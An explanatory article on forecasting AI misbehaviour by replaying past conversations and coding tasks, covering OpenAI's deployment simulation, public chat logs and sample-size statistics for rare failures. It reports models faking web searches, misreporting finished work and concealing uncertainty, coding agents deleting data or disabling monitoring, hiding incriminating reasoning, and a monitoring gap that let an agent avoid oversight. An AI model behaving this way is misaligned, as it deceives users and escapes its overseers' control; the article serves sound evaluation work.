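The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in the browser tool and presents them as a web search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. A developer who compared it with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to fall by 85%, but it more than tripled. In this case the simulation was worse than no forecast, because it would have falsely reassured the developer. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

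### The preregistered tests

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and statistical tests before they see the results, so that they can't choose whichever test gives the result they want. Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates would be more accurate than both the previous model's rates and rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above a stated frequency, and their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none.

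For the two comparisons, they scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count of failures would be if the forecast were true. If p is the forecast rate and K of N real responses failed, the score is:

> −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower is better. They then took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and averaged the differences.

They used a sign-flip test to check whether an average difference could be due to chance. If neither method is better, each category's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test calculates the average for every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the proportion of these averages that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

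Williams and colleagues ran the tests with three sets of numbers:

| Forecasts and data | Beat GPT-5.2's rates | p | Beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. The team made them after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 but without knowing the outcomes, which nobody on the team looked at until the following day.

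The table includes the last row because the team found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was a bug in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which improved once it was fixed. The other was a copying error: the filing listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error had made the previous model's rates look like a much worse guide than they were. Both corrections made the simulation compare less well with the alternatives, and the team deserves credit for publishing the history.

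After the corrections, there was no sign that the simulation predicted better overall than the previous model's rates. The average difference slightly favoured the old rates (p = 0.66).

This doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good, because a few common failures dominate the score. Fabricated facts counted against the simulation nearly twice as heavily as calculator hacking did, even though the forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of 2.5 and the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the average favours the simulation, and a test whose result can depend on one category out of 20 has little power to separate the methods.

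The simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. The old rates are a good forecast when little has changed, but they cannot predict a change, and developers test new models mainly because something might have changed.

The simulation narrowly beat Challenging Prompts. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them gave a result at least as favourable as the real one, hence the p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps all of these figures unchanged from June.

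### Why were the worst forecasts so wrong?

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, which is called environment error. It can also be wrong because people ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one, which Williams and colleagues call prefix error.

To separate the effect of the environment from that of the prefixes, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after release (GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4). The model and prompts are the same as in real use, so if the replayed responses fail at a different rate from the originals, and the gap is too large to be chance, the difference must come from the environment. They could then compare this replay with GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2, which has the same model and environment but different prefixes.

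The two errors multiply to give the total:

> forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate ÷ actual rate)

The first bracket is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. Say the pharmacy forecasts a failure rate of 6%, but the new assistant actually fails 10% of the time. Replaying the assistant on its own conversations gives a rate of 5%. The prefix error is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, so the old conversations were slightly harder than the new ones. The environment error is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, so the assistant failed half as often in the replay as in real use. The two errors partly cancel, which makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

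For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and a model would be unlikely to misuse the tool in the usual way if it didn't work normally. This second explanation is inferred from the nature of the behaviour, and the self-replay can't confirm it because it measures the size of the environment error but not its source.

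If environment error is mostly an engineering problem, the method should be easier to improve, because developers can fix their own software but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

An unreleased model has no traffic of its own to replay, but a developer can replay the old model on that model's traffic and use the error to correct the new model's forecast. However, the environment error in one model's replay isn't a dependable guide to the error in the next. Over the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues published the necessary rates, the correction helps in only four, and in the others it makes no difference or makes the forecast worse. It works well for harassment, where GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4.

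Prefix error was smaller in this study, but part of it was probably avoidable. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and the team checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations that began on 12 March, so even the newest prefixes were about six weeks old. Failure rates can change considerably in that time under the same model. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during that time, so users' behaviour may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that it may be better to use only the most recent traffic, although this narrower sample might miss seasonal patterns.

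These findings provide little evidence about a model that can do something new. If the pharmacy's new assistant accepts photographs of prescriptions, customers will send them, but no conversation with the old assistant contains one. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a change like that.

### Simulating the tools

Environment error is harder to fix when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting servers. The result of each call depends on the state of those files, programs and servers at the time, which the developer can't fully restore months later. The developer also can't safely connect an untested model to live systems, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict, such as deleting or leaking data.

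Williams and colleagues address this by using a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent being tested issues a command, the second model writes what the computer would have sent back. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

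On its own, the simulator had to guess what was in files that it had never seen. The team gave it four kinds of help:

- A record of what happened in the original task. If the new agent issues the same command, the simulator can return the same result, including any error message.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run many commands there for real.
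- A searchable database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, they showed a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the original and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked it to pick the original. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. Each aid they tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

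A result near 50% shows that this discriminator couldn't tell the difference, but a better one might. The team tried to make the test hard by alternately improving the discriminator's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, but both used the same underlying model and might share blind spots. In the same kind of test, the simulated version won 47.5% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 42% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.6 test used a newer discriminator, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at spotting simulations. The agent had changed as well, so the two figures can't show whether the discriminator caused the drop.

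A forecast depends on whether the replayed agent misbehaves as often as the real one, and a run could look convincing without meeting that standard. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the model misbehaved about as often as it had originally. OpenAI's announcement describes the rates as only just within the error bars, so the match is decent but not exact.

The record of the original task is also most useful when the new agent acts much like the old one. If the new agent acts differently, the simulator has less to copy from and has to invent more. This is likely to happen when the agent misbehaves in a new way.

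Even small details of the environment may matter. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation in which every tool works perfectly could make an agent look safer than it is. In a forum discussion of their work, one commenter suggests that tool errors also prompt models to remark that they may be in a test, and that this is why such remarks were rarer in the ordinary ChatGPT replays than in real use. The commenter offers this as an opinion, without data.

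### How OpenAI has used the method since

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its system cards. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, calls the method "still experimental" and says that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. One suspected cause is that personal details are removed from conversations before they are replayed. OpenAI thinks this may lead the grader to see fabricated facts where there are none, and may affect one model more than another. The card also notes that the forecasts cover only the model. ChatGPT has other safeguards, so users should see fewer failures than forecast.

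OpenAI did not use the GPT-5.6 card, from July, to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what GPT-5.5 actually did, which would have been the next real test. It had changed the simulation so much since making those forecasts that it judged a fair comparison infeasible.

In April, OpenAI forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in every 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet when OpenAI ran both models through the July version of the simulation, it found no significant difference between them on harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment rather than from the model. Freezing the graders is supposed to prevent this problem, but it only works if they stay frozen until after the release. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only one of these models for which OpenAI had fixed its forecasts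 without seeing the outcomes and then scored them.

The July card checks the quality of the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be chance, so the simulated environment still causes some error.

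The July forecasts compare simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, so any bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The original study used the same method to forecast the direction of change. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses) and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health. It also forecast a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. These were the four changes that passed a significance test at the 10% level, with no correction for the number of categories tested. With 20 categories, about two changes would be expected to pass even if nothing had changed, so one or two of these four may be noise.

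The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation badly underestimated this behaviour in GPT-5.4, so the result is reassuring only if the newer simulation can reproduce it in a model known to do it.

The best support for the method since the original study comes from coding agents inside OpenAI. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. When employees began using the model, monitoring of their real tasks showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't a clean forecast.

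OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, as other tests in the card suggest, but the monitor may also have missed some misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors for coding agents have relied on reading the model's chain of thought, and the card says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, which makes missed misbehaviour less likely in ordinary coding work but doesn't rule it out.

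All of these simulations used OpenAI's private records of its users and employees. Outside researchers can't get those records, so they can't repeat or check the forecasts.

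## Can outside evaluators use public chat logs instead?

Users' conversations are private, so a developer usually can't share them with a regulator, an academic or a rival. As a result, the developer being evaluated holds the best evidence about its own failures.

OpenAI tested whether public chat logs could replace private ones by running deployment simulations on WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, and comparing the results with its private records. Williams and colleagues report one version of the test in their paper, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report a larger one in an OpenAI blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat gave rough but useful estimates for ordinary chat and much worse ones for failures that involve tools.

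### Whose conversations are in WildChat?

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and apps. Visitors didn't need an account, but before chatting they had to agree to let the team collect their conversations and then confirm that the team could publish them. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They removed names, phone numbers and similar details before releasing the data.

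A free, anonymous chatbot attracts some kinds of people more than others. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of their users worked in or around IT, and that links posted on Reddit brought in members of a few communities. They also think anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of users' messages, about twice the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log. Nearly 90% of the flagged messages were sexual. A small group can account for much of this material. For example, 211 users sent the same jailbreak prompt, which asks for explicit stories, 3,903 times in total.

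*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the service may have appealed to people with low incomes and people in countries that ban ChatGPT. About a quarter of the users' IP addresses were in Russia or China. The paper also cites research showing that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot conversations.

It's harder to tell who is missing from the dataset. People who already had a ChatGPT account had little reason to use the service, and many people wouldn't agree to publish a conversation about their health or a legal problem. The dataset also has no conversations from after May 2024, so it can't show how people use the tools that chatbots have gained since then.

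OpenAI took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each. Unlike its samples of ChatGPT traffic, this sample did not give extra weight to long conversations. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations sampled had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

### How close were the estimates?

Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001).

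An outside evaluator may care more about which of two models fails less often. WildChat replays correctly identified that model 63.9% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.0025), but the replays still pointed to the wrong model more than a third of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll's blog post adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covers 19 categories of failure. Across the five models, the estimated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65. This is modest, since large differences between categories make a high correlation easy to get. For GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rates gave a correlation of 0.87, but outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes those rates.

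A stricter test is whether WildChat can rank the models within a single category, where differences between categories can't inflate the result. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, so WildChat captures some real differences between models. It also showed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though the original conversations came from models without that behavior.

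The estimates were least accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents: calculator hacking, lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

A few enormous errors must be raising that figure, so it doesn't describe a typical agentic category. The error factor can't be less than 1, so the average for these six categories must be at least 37, yet Sheahan and Carroll also report that 95% of all their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The weakness is still real, because the six categories also did significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance when failures are rare.

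Even this comparison may understate the problem for agents. The actual rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with many tool calls are much less common than in a coding product such as Codex. The test shows how well WildChat predicts tool-related failures in a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how well it predicts them in an agent that spends hours editing files.

OpenAI also had the advantage of running the replays with the same safety systems that it uses in ChatGPT. An outsider who reaches the model through the API may get different instructions, tools and filters, which would add to the error.

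### What if the grader can't see the model's reasoning?

OpenAI's graders for deception and similar misbehaviour normally read the model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually can't see. To find out how much this matters, OpenAI regraded the WildChat replays with the reasoning hidden, leaving only the replies and any tool calls.

The paper and the blog post give different average errors for these categories:

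| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Reasoning visible | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two extra models. If that is the whole explanation, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged more than 5, so the paper's figures may be too optimistic for other models.

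In both versions, hiding the reasoning made the average only somewhat worse. The difference reported in the paper wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The results also differed widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, after writing in its reasoning that it isn't sure. The reply looks the same as one from an assistant that had good grounds for confidence, so a grader that sees only the reply has to guess. Fabricated facts are hard to grade for the same reason, because OpenAI's definition requires the model to have indicated in its reasoning that the information is false. OpenAI's graders can detect harassment or graphic violence from the reply alone.

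### Comparing models from different companies

Anyone can send the same public prompts to every company's models, which allows a comparison that no company can make with its private records. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 to mark whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned. They didn't give it a list of failures because companies have different policies about what their models may do.

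They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, a researcher describes a scenario and an "auditor" model acts it out with the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. The target might be advising an investment firm when it finds a file saying that its instructions will change tomorrow to favour risky products. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or self-preservation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that introduced the tool, tested 14 models on 111 scenarios.

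The Petri ranking came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post by Anthropic researcher Jan Leike. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

The match is surprising because the prompts are so different. WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday requests, while Petri's scenarios are long and entirely synthetic. Anthropic found that the auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as human chat messages and contained the word "curious" 233 times as often.

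Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may reflect general tendencies that also appear in high-stakes situations. If so, easy-to-run tests on ordinary prompts would be informative about serious risks. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on common faults, such as making things up or being too compliant. In that case both methods measure a model's general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

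Petri's design makes the second explanation plausible. Anthropic says Petri is "not primarily built to be a benchmark" and describes its "misaligned behavior" score as a catch-all for anything concerning. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for behaviour such as undermining oversight would help test this explanation. If the WildChat ranking predicts the overall score but not the separate scores, the second explanation is probably correct.

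Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Leike reports that models from several companies became more aligned during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend with WildChat. Two measures that both improve over time will rank models similarly even if the measures have little else in common. Sheahan and Carroll also had to use release dates to infer which models the unlabeled points on Leike's chart represented.

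An OpenAI grader may also favour OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may be "marking its own homework". They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.971 and 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so this check mainly shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which OpenAI model does the grading.

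There is some evidence for this concern. When Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri transcripts, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs. The agreement with Leike's chart is somewhat reassuring, since a strong bias towards OpenAI would probably have produced a different order from the one Anthropic found, but there could still be a bias too small to change the order. Grading the same responses with another company's model, or having people label a sample, would be a better check.

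The WildChat prompts might favour some companies. Every earlier reply came from an OpenAI model, so a model from another company has to continue a conversation in an unfamiliar style. WildChat is also public, so developers can train on it, and those that did might get misleadingly good results. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear whether WildChat predicts failures as well for other companies' models as for OpenAI's, and they ask those companies to check it against their own records.

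### Newer logs and logs of tool use

WildChat-4.8M, an extended version of WildChat, continues until mid-2025 but only partly solves the problem of the dataset's age. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), more than 200,000 of its conversations probably came from someone running an automated agent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found such large spikes in the later data that it used only conversations from before September 2024. By that standard, the extension adds only four months of ordinary use.

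*ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations with several companies' chatbots from links that users had shared publicly. This avoids relying on a special research chatbot, but people tend to share conversations they find valuable or presentable. More than 70% of the conversations are with ChatGPT and under 1% are with Claude, so the dataset does little to help compare companies.

Public records of coding agents have improved more:

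| Dataset | Sessions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* (2026) | Almost 18,000, with 2 million tool calls | Early adopters who chose to publish their logs |
| *AgentLogs* (2026) | 635,886, from 40,565 GitHub projects | Nearly all from one agent, GitHub's Copilot |

These logs might support a public version of the coding simulation that OpenAI ran on its employees' tasks, since outsiders can often retrieve the old versions of public code that the simulated tools would need. But the logs cover only programming, while many agents do other work, such as handling email or buying things. Nobody appears to have checked whether replaying these sessions predicts how often agents fail in private use, and Williams and colleagues say agents would need separate validation.

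The WildChat method also lacks independent tests. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for failures in the original replies from 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, excluding explicit and adversarial ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) similarly examined 20,574 coding sessions. Both studies describe the failures of earlier systems, but neither tests whether replays can predict those of a new one. The only evidence for that comes from OpenAI, which owned the models, the graders and the private records used to check the results.

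Developers could strengthen this evidence without publishing anyone's conversations by testing public datasets against their private records and releasing the comparison, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest and OpenAI did. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures, unless an evaluator could work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators controlled access to internal systems, incident logs and records of what agents did. In a pilot, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a developer was monitoring only activity labelled as coming from the coding agent Claude Code. Changing one setting removed the label and let an agent avoid monitoring.

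## How many prompts does it take to find a rare failure?

Even a perfect grader can't detect a failure that never occurs in the sample. We assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes, so the only obstacles are the number of prompts and how the evaluator chose them.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, it passes on one randomly drawn prompt with probability 1 − p, and on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

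> 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation works well when p is small. The expected number of failures is np. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant states a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers. A test with 1,000 questions will contain one dangerous answer on average, but 37% of such tests will contain none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, np has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the pharmacy needs about 3,000 questions.

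The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n prompts produce no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if 100,000 responses contain no failures, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

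| True failure rate | Chance of at least one in 1 million conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

Williams and colleagues use the third row as an example of a catastrophic failure that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss. A service that gives a billion responses a day would produce that failure about 100 times daily.

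Measuring a failure rate takes many more prompts than seeing one failure. With 10 failures in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about half the observed rate to nearly twice that rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 failures, or 10 million responses if the rate is 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's forecast of 1.3 extremist responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 was apparently based on about two flagged responses, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The actual rate was 4.6, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the error.

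### Near-duplicates and repeated responses

These formulas apply to independent prompts. Prompts built from the same template tend to pass or fail together, and so do multiple responses to the same prompt, so each additional prompt or response adds less information than an independent prompt would.

Suppose an evaluator has n responses in groups of k, and any two responses in the same group have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the grouping makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 all the responses in a group pass or fail together. If one response has variance σ², the total for a group has variance kσ² from the individual responses plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. That is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance of k independent responses, a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing by it gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative:

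> effective sample size = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For example, Singapore's government technology agency made 33,600 prompts from 1,600 originals, in groups of 21. These would be equivalent to 11,200 independent prompts if ρ were 0.1, and to about 3,050 if it were 0.5.

When the model never fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count groups instead of prompts. Passing all 33,600 prompts would show that fewer than about 3 in 1,600 requests have a version on which the model fails, a much weaker claim than 3 in 33,600.

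Repeated responses to the same prompt raise the same problem. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that causes no failure the first time may cause one later. Each prompt has its own failure probability, and the overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities. If 1% of the pharmacy's questions always cause a failure and the rest never do, ρ is 1 and a second answer to the same question adds no information. If every question causes a failure 1% of the time, ρ is 0 and a second answer is as informative as an answer to a new question. For a fixed number of responses, using a new prompt each time estimates the overall rate at least as well as repeating prompts.

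Repetition is better suited to finding out whether a particular prompt can cause a failure at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. They first collected one response per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 responses per request with normal randomness:

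| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Like a Best-of-N success rate, the right-hand column doesn't show how often users would get a harmful response. It also depends heavily on the grader being perfect. A grader that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in that column even if the model never failed.

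An evaluator can learn more from rewording a prompt than from repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request, and some of them changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to elicit harm. So ρ can be well below 1 for rewordings, and a test that uses only one wording of each request can easily miss a wording that elicits a harmful response.

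### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

The rule of three is for one kind of failure that the evaluator has already defined. For their preregistered prediction about new kinds of misaligned behaviour, Williams and colleagues had to state a frequency above which none would appear, without knowing what a new kind would look like. They worked it out as follows:

1. They required a new kind of failure to occur at least 10 times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations, and assumed that their audit would recognise any kind that did.
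2. They assumed that there would be at most 10 new kinds.
3. They accepted a 5% chance that any of these would fall short of 10 occurrences. Dividing this equally allows 0.5% for each kind. The chance of at least one shortfall can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the kinds are related.
4. They found the lowest rate, θ, at which a kind would occur fewer than 10 times with a probability of no more than 0.5%:

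> P[Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9] ≤ 0.005

The expected count has to be about 20, because with an expected count of 10, the actual count would be 9 or lower in 46% of samples. An expected count of 20 in 700,000 is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000.

Most of the increase over the rule of three comes from requiring 10 occurrences. Allowing for 10 different kinds costs much less:

| Requirement | Expected count needed | Rate per 100,000 |
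|---|---|---|
| One kind, at least 1 occurrence | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| One kind, at least 10 occurrences | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| Up to 10 kinds, at least 10 occurrences each | 20.0 | 2.86 |

A rarer failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses still has a 17% chance of appearing at least 10 times in this sample. But a failure just below the threshold could happen about 28,000 times in every billion responses without contradicting OpenAI's prediction.

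The 700,000 conversations took place after the release. Under the same rules, an audit of the roughly 200,000 replayed GPT-5.2 conversations would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000, which is higher than GPT-5.4's actual rates for self-harm, extremism and several other known categories. A new problem as common as those could easily go unnoticed until the model was in use.

### Testing more of the risky cases

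An evaluator who can guess where failures are likely can sample those cases at a higher rate, then weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest using this method in later versions of deployment simulation to measure rarer failures.

Suppose the pharmacy has a log of 100,000 questions and can afford to test 1,000. A keyword filter marks 1,000 of the logged questions as risky. Unknown to the pharmacy, the new assistant would fail on 100 of these and on 10 of the other 99,000, so the true failure rate is 110 per 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one failure, and a third of such samples would contain none. Instead, the pharmacy tests 500 questions from each group:

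| | Risky | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the log | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Questions tested | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 198 |
| Weight of each result | 2 | 198 |
| Failures found | 48 | 0 |

The estimate is 48 × 2 + 0 × 198 = 96 failures per 100,000, close to the true 110. Without the weights, the pharmacy would report 48 failures in 1,000, a rate more than 40 times too high. This design has less than half the standard error of a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 5,000 questions to be as precise.

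The estimate is weakest for the ordinary group, where one failure among the 500 questions would have raised the estimated total from 96 to 294. None of them failed, but by the rule of three, the failure rate among ordinary questions could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean almost 600 failures that the filter didn't anticipate. The pharmacy can therefore only say with confidence that the overall rate is below about 0.7%. A random sample of 1,000 with one failure would have lowered that limit to 0.47%. Oversampling measures the expected failures more precisely, but it leaves fewer tests for finding unexpected ones.

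Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had been running for more than a year. It gives each item of content a sampling weight:

> weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

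The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, however safe the item looks.

Pinterest is more likely to sample items with high risk scores, but it doesn't count a high score as evidence that an item breaks a policy. A language model labels the sampled items, usually 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area. To estimate prevalence, Pinterest divides each item's views by its chance of selection, adds up the results for the violating items, and divides by the same sum for all sampled items. The model's labeling errors must be accounted for separately.

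In three policy areas, adding the risk score to the weights yielded 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates. But Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on 300,000 simulated items whose true labels they knew. With 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. This happened because a few items that the risk score had rated as safe had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

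To watch for this, Pinterest tracks an effective sample size for unequal weights, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is an item's views divided by its chance of selection. It equals the number of draws when every a is the same and approaches 1 when one item dominates. It doesn't correct for near-duplicates. A low value also isn't always bad. In the pharmacy example it would be about 510 out of 1,000, even though the weighted estimate is more precise than a random sample's. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violating items.

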